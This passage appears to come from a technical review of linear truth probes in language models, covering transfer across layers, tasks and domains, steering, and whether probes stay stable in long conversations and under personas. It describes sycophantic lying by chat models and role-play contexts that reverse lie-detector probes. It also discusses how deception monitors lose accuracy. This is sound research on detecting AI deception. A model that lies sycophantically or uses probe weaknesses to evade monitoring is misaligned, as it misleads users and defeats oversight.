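Most of this early work examined a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. On affirmative statements about cities, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both.

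The sizes of the two components explain the change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of truth in the model.

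The usual way of choosing a layer would not have revealed this, because accuracy on affirmative statements was already near its maximum at layer 4. Two teams studying the same model could publish opposite conclusions if one stopped at layer 7 and the other went on to the middle layers. The choice of layer may also matter for *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which selected its layer for the polarity test using only affirmative statements.

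Poulis and colleagues also found that changing the subject sometimes reduced a probe's performance less than changing the difficulty. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model can check a list of two by looking up each city separately, but a list of five requires keeping count. The team acknowledges that harder statements are also longer, so length may explain some of the loss.

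Some probes did better when a question such as "Is the following correct?" came before each statement. With the question, the probe for one-step sums scored 1.0 on the city statements. The probe for two-step sums, which had transferred weakly without it, scored 0.96.

### Seven tasks and seven directions

Azizian and colleagues made the most systematic case against a shared direction. They used seven datasets: three of mostly general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), one of reading comprehension (SQuAD), one of biology questions (BioASQ), and two of mathematics problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The models they tested, including Qwen2.5 7B, answered each question, and another language model graded the answer as correct or incorrect. The probe was used to predict that grade from the activation at the end of the answer.

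Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, and biology and mathematics were the most isolated. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, cosine similarity explained 35% of the variance in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new task.

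The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for cosines below 0.5. With 3,584 coordinates, a cosine of 0.4 is about 24 times the chance level, so the probes may overlap considerably.

Azizian and colleagues then trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These worked as well as ordinary probes, yet most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the coordinates with nonzero weights. This low overlap may overstate how much the probes differ. When several coordinates carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one or two of them, and a small change in the data can determine which. Two sparse probes could then use different coordinates and still give nearly identical scores.

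The team also plotted the activations and found that tasks formed separate clusters, with right and wrong answers much closer together. A constant shift can separate the clusters without changing any direction, so this doesn't show that the truth directions differ.

The experiments on mixed tasks are more informative. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also did substantially worse, even though the team chose the weights using data from the seventh task. Replacing the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose among them did not help. But probes trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the task-specific ones.

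This last result was about as good as the result of adding up the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues take the match as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping probes would interfere with one another. But probes interfere only if their directions conflict, and seven identical probes would also add up to a probe that works on every task.

The failures matter in practice, whatever their cause. The team tried to set a threshold on a new task so that the probe would approve at most 30% of wrong answers. An ordinary probe approved 34% on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks and runs, with an 80th percentile of 69%. A method designed for several tasks lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then approved only 24% of correct answers.

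### Truth in five domains, and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Hase, Kriegeskorte and Shauli Ravfogel, proposes that a model has some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in a few, and some that work in only one. If so, two probes can fail to transfer because each relied on domain-specific directions, even though a general one was available.

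They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A language model wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four, and an existing dataset supplied 4,000 statements about conduct. They also built two datasets of lies:

- *Sycophantic lying.* The model answers a science question and then gets it again from a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular answer. If the model abandons its first answer for the user's, that counts as a lie. Llama did this in 8.5% of cases.
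- *Expectation-inverted lying.* The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then counts as the lie, because it violates what the user asked for.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth transferred well between those kinds (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example) but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. One probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probes.

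On expectation-inverted statements, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score 0, because the labels are the reverse of literal truth, and a probe that perfectly tracked compliance with the request would score 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probe tracked neither consistently. The labels for sycophantic lying are not reversed, so there the probe seems not to detect what separates the lies from the honest answers.

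### Why one cosine predicts transfer and the other does not

The plain cosine between two probes was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer. It explained 56% of the variance in transfer scores. The Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the target data vary along it, explained 98%.

Ying and colleagues later showed why. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples in the target dataset, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores are bell-shaped and the groups equally large, then

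AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a linear probe can separate the target's two groups very well, the Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred probe and the target's best linear probe is approximately

MC = s / √(4 + s²)

Both depend only on s and level off in similar ways as s grows. The table compares the AUROC with the line 0.5 + MC/√π, whose slope is the theoretical value at s = 0.

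| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The relationship also held in two smaller models and for concepts other than truth. On eight general language tasks, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 94% of the variance in transfer, while plain cosine explained 6%. The relationship was weaker when the target's reference direction was a difference of means (79%), and in simulations, unequal groups weakened it too.

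The derivation also means that the 98% is not further evidence that domains share a truth feature, because the Mahalanobis cosine and transfer are nearly the same measurement. Computing that cosine requires a probe trained on labelled target data, and anyone with those labels could measure transfer directly. The close match does show that a plain cosine near zero can't establish that domains lack a shared truth feature. This removes much of the support that Azizian and colleagues drew from their cosines, but it doesn't affect the drops in transfer they found.

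### Separating general directions from specific ones

To show that general and specific directions coexist, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* removed them in stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains, remove its direction from every activation, and train another on what remains. Repeat until there are five general directions.
2. Do the same for smaller groups of domains that still share directions, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
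3. Train probes on single domains with what is left, again removing each direction before finding the next.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test of deception about insider trading. Each direction from the last stage was highly accurate in its own domain and mostly near chance in the others.

The five general directions may not be five features, because removing a probe's direction doesn't remove everything that separates the groups. In the earlier example, where the two group means differ by (1, 1) and the best probe is (0.25, 1), about half of the distance between the means remains after the probe's direction is removed. A second probe, perpendicular to the first, would still separate the groups, but less well.

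The domain-specific directions don't transfer, as expected, because the procedure has already removed what the domains share. The more important finding is that truth was still readable in each domain after that removal. But a direction that works on only one dataset might encode a quirk of that dataset, such as how the language model phrased its false claims.

A second experiment gives better evidence against a single direction. The team used LEACE, which removes all linear information about a label, to erase truth in one domain. New probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on their own data, which would be impossible if all domains relied on one direction. These probes also still transferred to some domains but not others. A model fitted to these results assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, and less to directions shared by all domains or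 specific to one.

### Steering with general and specific directions

If the model used the general direction to decide what to say, adding it should affect answers at least as much as adding a specific one. The team tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, each paired with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type. They measured how steering changed the correct answer's log-probability minus the wrong answer's. This difference rose by 0.05 on average across 14 specific directions, but fell by 0.07 with the general direction.

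Both effects are small. A change of 0.05 makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering did almost nothing when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, and had the most effect when the model was already confident and right. The useful specific directions worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely, whereas the general direction raised the probability of both answers, but raised that of the wrong answer more.

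The researchers offer two explanations. The general direction may be a mixture that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use. Or the test may favour specific directions, because it uses only factual questions and most of the specific directions came from factual datasets. The general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports the second explanation. A fairer comparison would also test steering on sycophancy and the other domains.

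### What post-training changed

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into a chat assistant through further training, called post-training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared models before and after post-training. In the base versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. The probe directions for ordinary truth and sycophancy were also less similar in the chat versions.

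The researchers suggest that this shift could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiment shows only that the two changes occur together, and nobody has reversed the shift to see whether sycophancy falls. The result is also less robust in another model family, Qwen2.5, where the separation appeared in the 7B and 14B models only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights.

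Further training doesn't always disrupt a truth direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to judge whether answers were correct. After the fine-tuning, the accuracy of a probe trained beforehand rose from 69% to 75% on tasks not used to train the probe or fine-tune the model. This kind of training rewards the model for making truth easy to read, which post-training for a helpful assistant isn't designed to do.

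### Why the two papers disagree

The two teams' results agree on one experiment. Each team trained a single probe on all the domains together and found that it nearly matched the specialised probes. Azizian and colleagues emphasised the small shortfall, while the spectrum team emphasised the success.

Neither reading settles whether the domains share a truth feature. Suppose that truth in three domains lies along three perpendicular axes, with statements at (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). A probe trained on the first domain gives every statement in the other two a score of 0, so it does no better than chance on them. A probe trained on all three can use the weights (1, 1, 1), which classify every statement correctly even though the domains share no truth axis. If training omits the third domain, the weights become (1, 1, 0), and the probe performs at chance on that domain.

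A joint probe therefore shows that one direction can work for all the domains it was trained on, but only success on a domain left out of training shows that the domains have something in common. By this standard, the best evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* for a general direction is the pairwise transfer among the five kinds of truth. The joint probe provides little evidence about whether sycophantic lying has anything in common with them.

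The papers also label different things. The tests of five kinds of truth use statements that the model didn't write, often in pairs that differ by a few words. Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers, so the correct and incorrect examples come from different questions. A probe can therefore score well by recognising hard questions. Difficulty might depend on the number of steps in a mathematics problem but on how obscure a person is in a trivia question, so such a probe would fail on new tasks even if the model had a general truth direction.

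Other work on model errors gives mixed results. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested six subject areas in five models and found an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject but 0.563 across subjects. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, all six transfers among three datasets beat the baseline. Transfer also varies by model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested correctness probes on three datasets and measured their margin over a baseline that always guesses the more common label. A Llama model's probes kept 81% of this margin on new datasets. Gemma's probes had the largest margin on the datasets they were trained on but fell below the baseline on new ones. Qwen's probes, which were weak even on their training datasets, also fell below it.

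A third difference is the format. Four of the five kinds of truth are short claims that follow the request "Please tell me a fact". Azizian and colleagues' seven tasks range from trivia to multi-step mathematics, and some include a passage to read, so their transfer scores reflect changes in format and length as well as subject. The spectrum team also chose its layer and probe type by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, which favours high transfer scores among them.

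A decisive experiment would vary these factors one at a time. For example, it could use one set of questions, train one probe on the model's own answers and another on supplied answers, and test both on the same new subjects. Until someone does this, the disagreement over whether truth directions are "orthogonal" or "domain-general" reflects differences between datasets as much as different views of the model.

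### Leaving one dataset out

Two other teams have run the leave-one-out test on supplied answers. Liu and colleagues first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82% accurate there and 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where chance is 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. Accuracy on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task, rose to 69%. Adding those eight to the training mix raised it to 79%, so a probe trained only on other tasks misses some of the information it could use.

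Adding the target to the training data raised the accuracy of a difference-of-means direction from 70% to 72%, a smaller gain than the trained probe's. This direction may depend more on what the tasks share, but it is less accurate than the trained probe can be. The variety of tasks mattered much more than the number of examples, since 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of this test with more models. They first reduced the activations to the five dimensions most closely related to correctness, then trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. The table gives the average AUROC on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). The last column comes from a separate run with eight dimensions.

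| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets, target left out | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On the science and common-sense questions, joint training raised the AUROC of the three largest models by 0.23 to 0.42. The perpendicular axes in the example above could not produce this gain, so these datasets share a component of truth that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA fails to isolate. But the size of Mistral's gain is uncertain, because its transfer scores varied by about 0.20 between seeds.

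Reducing the activations to five dimensions helped even without joint training. In Qwen2 7B, it raised the TruthfulQA probe's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on science questions and from 0.47 to 0.61 on common-sense questions. Full probes may therefore sometimes fail to transfer because of noise in the many dimensions they can use. This could also be true of the probes that Azizian and colleagues trained on all 3,584 coordinates.

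Joint training hardly helped the GPT-2 models, which gained between 0.3 and 5.2 points. They are the smallest models in the study and the only base models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether size or post-training makes the difference. Cho and colleagues also excluded a fifth dataset, HaluEval, from their averages because its format is so different. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had a magnitude of 0.08, and the team calls them essentially orthogonal. But scores as low as 0.18 indicate that the probe had picked up something relevant with the wrong sign, which a plain cosine can easily fail to show.

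The next table sorts the results by the two main differences between the opposing papers.

| What the labels describe | Target left out of training | Target included |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied answers | 69% accuracy (Liu and colleagues); AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91 in chat models (Cho and colleagues) | 79% accuracy (Liu and colleagues) |
| The model's own answers | Substantial losses on every task (Azizian and colleagues) | Slightly below task-specific probes (Azizian and colleagues) |

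Good evidence supports a shared component of truth for supplied answers, at least in chat models, but the evidence is much weaker for answers the model generates itself. The second case matters more for a lie detector, which has to judge the model's own output.

### Splitting a direction into shared and specific parts

Joint training gives one direction and doesn't show how much each dataset departs from it. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, introduces a method called CARE that estimates both. In its simplest form, the idea is to write the direction found in environment e, which could be a dataset or a type of prompt, as

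dₑ = v + uₑ

where v is the same in every environment and uₑ is specific to one. Negation fits this form exactly, with g as the shared part and +q or −q as the specific part. If the specific parts are small, one direction is enough for the concept. If they are large, the researcher needs several.

The paper tested CARE on subject–verb agreement and on detecting harmful prompts, using datasets in which the label was correlated to varying degrees with an irrelevant property. CARE remained reliable for measuring and changing the concept when the data shifted. It has not been tested on truth, where sycophantic lying would be a hard case.

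Any method of this kind depends on the environments used in training. If all the training statements are affirmative, q is constant and becomes part of the "shared" component, so the resulting direction can still reverse on negated statements. A researcher who suspects that polarity, format or sycophancy affects a direction therefore has to train on environments that differ in that respect, and should hold out at least one more to check the result.

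## Testing within a conversation and across personas

A lie detector fitted on single questions has to work in the middle of long conversations, often while the model plays a character. Testing within conversations is therefore more realistic than testing on a set of unrelated datasets. It is also convenient, because a researcher can stop after any turn and ask the same question again.

### Two procedures and what each can miss

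The simpler procedure fits a direction with nothing before the question, then scores the same labelled items along that direction after each turn. It needs only one training set and matches how deployed probes are used. But a change in the scores could mean that the items moved along the direction, that the feature now lies along a different direction, or that the conversation added the same vector to every activation.

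The alternative is to refit the direction after each turn and compare the fitted directions by cosine, with a split-half ceiling for each turn. Refitting can find the new direction of a feature that has moved, whereas a fixed probe would show only a loss of accuracy. But refitting requires labelled items in every context, and the choice of items or labels can determine the result. For example, when a model plays a believer in a flat Earth, a researcher can label "The Earth is flat" by whether it is true or by whether the character would say it. The two labellings can give opposite directions from the same activations.

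Used together, the procedures separate most of the possibilities, provided that the researcher tests both generic items and items about the conversation's topic.

| Fixed direction, generic items | Fixed direction, topic items | Direction refitted on generic items | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Same | Nothing relevant has moved |
| Works | Reversed | Same | The topic items have moved along a stable direction |
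| Reversed | Reversed | Opposite | The direction follows something that the context reversed, such as the expected answer |
| Chance | Chance | Different, and works | The feature now lies along another direction |
| Chance | Chance | No direction works | A linear probe can no longer read the feature |

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues used the fixed-direction procedure on Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote yes/no questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and the team removed ambiguous questions by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the topic of one conversation. The team appended each possible answer to the question and read the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token, so they could also score answers that Gemma would not have given.

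They trained a logistic regression on generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and summarised its scores as a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

Here φ is the classifier's score, aᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the other answer. Suppose the factual answer to a question is "No", and in an empty context "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If "No" scores −2 and "Yes" scores −1 after a conversation, the question adds −1. A probe with its threshold at zero would classify both answers as non-factual, while the margin shows that their order has reversed. Because the margin is a sum, a few strongly reversed questions can outweigh many slightly positive ones.

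The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces opposite day and the model then answers two questions wrongly. The separation between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the announcement and reversed over the next two turns. A direction for ethics, fitted the same way, also reversed. This result matches the third row of the table, at least for the fixed direction. In an empty context, the factual answer is also the answer the user expects, so a classifier can't distinguish factual answers from expected ones.

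Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set. The expected answer is then factual in only half of the examples, so a component that tracks the expected answer no longer helps the classifier. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the effect of polarity for the same reason.

### Generic facts held while topic answers reversed

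The main experiments used this more robust direction. In one conversation, taken from earlier published work, a model discusses its own consciousness. In another, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had not produced either conversation, so the team replayed the text through Gemma as if it had.

Margins for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but margins for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, judging by its accuracy in each context.

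| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The boundary between generic and topical questions is not always clear. Questions about the model's identity count as generic, yet accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after a conversation in which the model claims to be a god. The labels for questions about consciousness are also open to dispute, and the team chose the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

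When Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's messages in the consciousness conversation, the margins reversed in much the same way as when the replies were written for it. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one asserting that they are conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

Stories changed the margins much less than the conversations did. The margins hardly changed after the model told a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed more after a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name.

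The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to context, or the smallest may be worse at processing it. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly in an empty context, so the longer tests had no reliable baseline.

### Did the direction move, or the contents?

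The direction still sorts generic facts correctly after a long conversation, so the second row of the table fits best. The main change is in where particular claims lie along the direction. Someone who tested the probe on a standard set of facts would see high accuracy and have no warning that it now ranks answers about the current topic backwards.

This reading needs some qualification because the team did not refit the direction within each conversation. The direction for generic facts could have turned considerably, and a probe with wide margins would still have classified them correctly. The team also chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in the target conversations, which biases the result toward stability on those questions. That choice probably does not explain the whole contrast, since the sets of questions kept the same order at every later layer.

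The results also depend on how the direction is extracted. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test with contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that scores the two answers to a yes/no question consistently. They kept the 70 of 100 runs whose directions classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions.

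The robust direction may also still contain something besides factuality. Opposite day reverses every answer, whereas a role reverses only those on which the character disagrees with the facts. A component meaning "consistent with what this speaker has been claiming" would hardly vary in the training data, so training would do little to remove it. In the chakras conversation, that component could reverse the topic margins even if the model still encoded the truth elsewhere. Adding other role-plays to the training set and testing on a held-out role would help separate the two explanations.

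The steering results don't settle the matter either, because they involve a different direction. Steering has to happen before the model answers, so the team fitted a new direction at the preceding token to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to say yes in an empty context, but more likely to say no at the end of the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects in both contexts. A successful steering test in one long conversation is therefore weak evidence about how steering will work in another.

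### Role-play or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as the model's activations adapting to the role it is playing, rather than the model coming to believe in chakras. Their best evidence is the two-sided argument, since a belief would be unlikely to reverse with every message. In a further experiment that supports their interpretation, the user ends the chakras conversation by telling the model that it has been undergoing an evaluation and asking it to report any problems. After the model criticises its earlier replies, the topic margin moves substantially back towards the correct answers but remains negative.

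The story experiments provide less support than they seem to. Reading fiction doesn't usually change a person's beliefs either, so both accounts predict a small effect.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied the question with historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They wrote two kinds of false statements on matching topics: ones that a character such as Darwin would have accepted, for instance that light travels through an aether, and ones that the character would have rejected. They then used a truth probe trained without any persona to score both kinds while Llama 3.3 70B played the character.

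Prompting made the model identify as the character in every test, but it changed the truth scores little. For all 15 characters, the probe gave the character's own errors higher truth scores than other false statements. This effect was in the expected direction but was too small to count as the model representing the claims as true.

This result seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The experiments differ in their models, their probes and the text before the statement. A persona prompt describes a character, whereas the chakras conversation has the model assert the disputed claims turn after turn. The statement's position probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's message and found similar results when they scored them in the model's own turn. Running both probes on the same conversations would show which of the remaining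 differences matters.

Training can shift false beliefs further toward "true" than prompting can. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.124. The largest shift, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model misbehave broadly. That figure is for false statements about historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

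The team tested the misaligned model with both the original truth probe and a refitted one. The cosine between the two probes was about 0.58, an angle of about 55°, which shows that the direction had turned. But the shifts measured with the original probe were as large as those measured with the refitted one, or larger, so the turn doesn't account for the result.

Lampinen and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their findings because they tested few conversations and few concepts, and because asking the question may itself change the role the model plays. In their main experiments, they read activations after the answer, so the results can't show that the direction causes the answer. They also don't know what mechanism produces the reversals.

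### Following a direction turn by turn

If roles explain the reversals, measuring the role directly would help. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) prompted three open models to play 275 characters and averaged the activations over their responses. They then subtracted the characters' average from the default assistant's average to get a direction that indicates how assistant-like a response is.

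The team then kept this axis fixed and tracked where responses fell on it during 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. Responses stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted coding or writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's last message predicted where the next response would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but only weakly predicted how far it would move from the previous response (R² of 0.10). A role can therefore change quickly when the user's message changes, which is consistent with the swings in the two-sided argument.

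A single conversation can be very misleading, however. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue from opposing positions for ten rounds. They fitted a direction for whether one copy agreed with the other, pooling the turns so that the direction did not depend on any one of them. Within a conversation, the score along this direction switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and dataset.

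Pure noise would give a similar figure. Three independent random numbers can come in six equally likely orders, and in four of these the second number is the highest or the lowest, so a random sequence changes direction about two-thirds of the time. The models' stated opinions changed much less often, so the swings in the score are weak evidence about any one conversation.

Averaging over many conversations showed a clearer pattern. The internal score rose with the share of models that agreed, but after a change of opinion, the models stated their agreement before the score fully reflected it. A stability test should therefore use many conversations, or at least many questions at each turn, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

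### Directions that the context creates

Some features are defined by the context itself, so there is no direction to fit in an empty context. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned familiar words such as "apple" to the points of a graph and gave Llama 3.1 8B the sequence of words from a random walk along its connections. Which words were neighbours could not be inferred from their ordinary meanings. With enough context, the model began to predict words in line with the graph, and the first two principal components of its activations came to show the graph's layout. This arrangement can be found only by refitting directions after the model has seen enough of the walk.

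*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicated the effect in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2 13B. One of its measures was whether neighbouring words' activations grew more alike as the context grew. In some combinations of model and graph, the arrangement formed early and then degraded. The models also had trouble using what they had learned in context, so a clear geometric pattern is not enough to show that a model can use it.

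The structure of activations changes even over the course of ordinary text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the same position across many texts and estimated how many dimensions they vary in, which rose steadily with position. The correlation between two activations also depended on their position in the text, not just on the distance between them. Up to 80% of an activation's variance lay in the span of the previous 500 activations. For comparison, 500 random directions in a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B would capture about 22% of evenly spread variance, and more if the variance is concentrated.

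These findings conflict with what SAEs assume. An SAE's training objective adds up a separate reconstruction error and a separate sparsity penalty for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming, before seeing the data, that the active entries at each token are independent of those at every other token and follow the same distribution:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

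Here z_t is the list of entry strengths at token t. The number of active entries should therefore not grow with the context either. If an SAE can use only 50 entries per token but the activations vary locally in 80 dimensions, it has to represent even nearby activations with different sets of entries. So if an entry stops activating late in a conversation, that is poor evidence that its feature is gone, because other entries may have replaced it.

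An assumption of this kind is only a preference, though, and doesn't prevent an SAE from learning codes that are correlated over time. Whether it does harm is an empirical question. To find out, the team built a method that models the context explicitly:

1. An attention layer predicts as much as it can of the current activation from the preceding ones. This gives the predictable part.
2. A standard SAE encodes what remains, which is the new information at this token.
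3. The sum of the two parts, both built from one dictionary, has to reconstruct the activation.

The method, called Temporal SAE in the ICLR 2026 version of *Priors in time*, reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. *Priors in time* then split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and used CKA to compare each part with the learned codes. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow part, while ordinary SAE codes scored at most 0.37. With the fast part, the SAEs scored 0.54 and the predictable code 0.18. In stories, the predictable code grouped tokens by event, whereas the SAEs mostly grouped them by word. Only the predictable code clearly recovered the graph from random walks.

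This could be useful for stability tests because a role or topic changes slowly, while the content of each token changes quickly. However, the study did not test factuality or refusal. The method still assumes that the new information at each token is independent of the rest, and it worked less well in late layers, where the predictable part no longer dominated. When the team edited the predictable code to place the model at another point of the graph, predictions changed as expected for only four of nine points.

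### Refitting under a persona

Most published trait vectors come from a model acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, extracted them again while the model played other characters. The same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different vector under each persona. Random error in the vectors would not explain these differences, because they were consistent across traits and personas and corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and in what steering did.

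Part of the change may come from the texts being contrasted. An assertive nurse and an assertive pirate use different words, which could change the vector much as the framing texts changed Noël's directions. Whatever the cause, a monitor that uses the assistant's vector would still work less well when the persona changes.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found more in common between personas. They had Gemma 3 27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a utility score for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation at the end of the task prompt. The predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training.

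The team then applied the assistant's probe to activations from six other personas. The hardest test was an "evil" persona, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. If the probe predicted only what the assistant likes, this correlation should also have been negative.

In a related test with prefilled responses, the probe scored harmful replies 4.52 points lower than benign ones under the assistant persona and 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A stable direction should produce this reversal, because preferences are supposed to vary with the persona. In the chakras conversation, by contrast, a reversal meant that the probe no longer tracked the facts. The complete reversal between personas occurred only in Gemma and only in the model's own turn. In Qwen-3.5-122B, and in the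 user's turn of both models, the gap narrowed without changing sign.

Steering gave a more uniform result. The team added the assistant's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they varied the steering strength from one extreme to the other, the average chance across personas that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 5% to 95%. Yet in open conversation, the same direction made the evil persona more evil and did not measurably change how evil the assistant was. So whether steering counts as stable depends on how one describes the outcome.

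Gilg and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each of the seven personas. The average cosine between these probes was only 0.09, an angle of about 85°, and the highest was 0.31. These low cosines seem to contradict the transfer results, but Gilg and colleagues argue that transfer is the better evidence of shared features, because probes with different weights can still give similar scores. Ying and colleagues found the same pattern for truth, with good transfer and a plain cosine near zero. Their Mahalanobis cosine would directly test whether the persona probes give similar scores.

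Noisy estimates could also have lowered the cosines. The team refit the assistant's probe after removing one source of tasks at a time, and the new probes had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original, but each refit reused most of the data. When an estimate averages over examples, keeping 3,000 of 4,000 examples gives an expected cosine of √0.75, or 0.87, even if the estimate is pure noise. A split-half ceiling for each persona, found by comparing probes fit on separate halves of its data, would be more informative.

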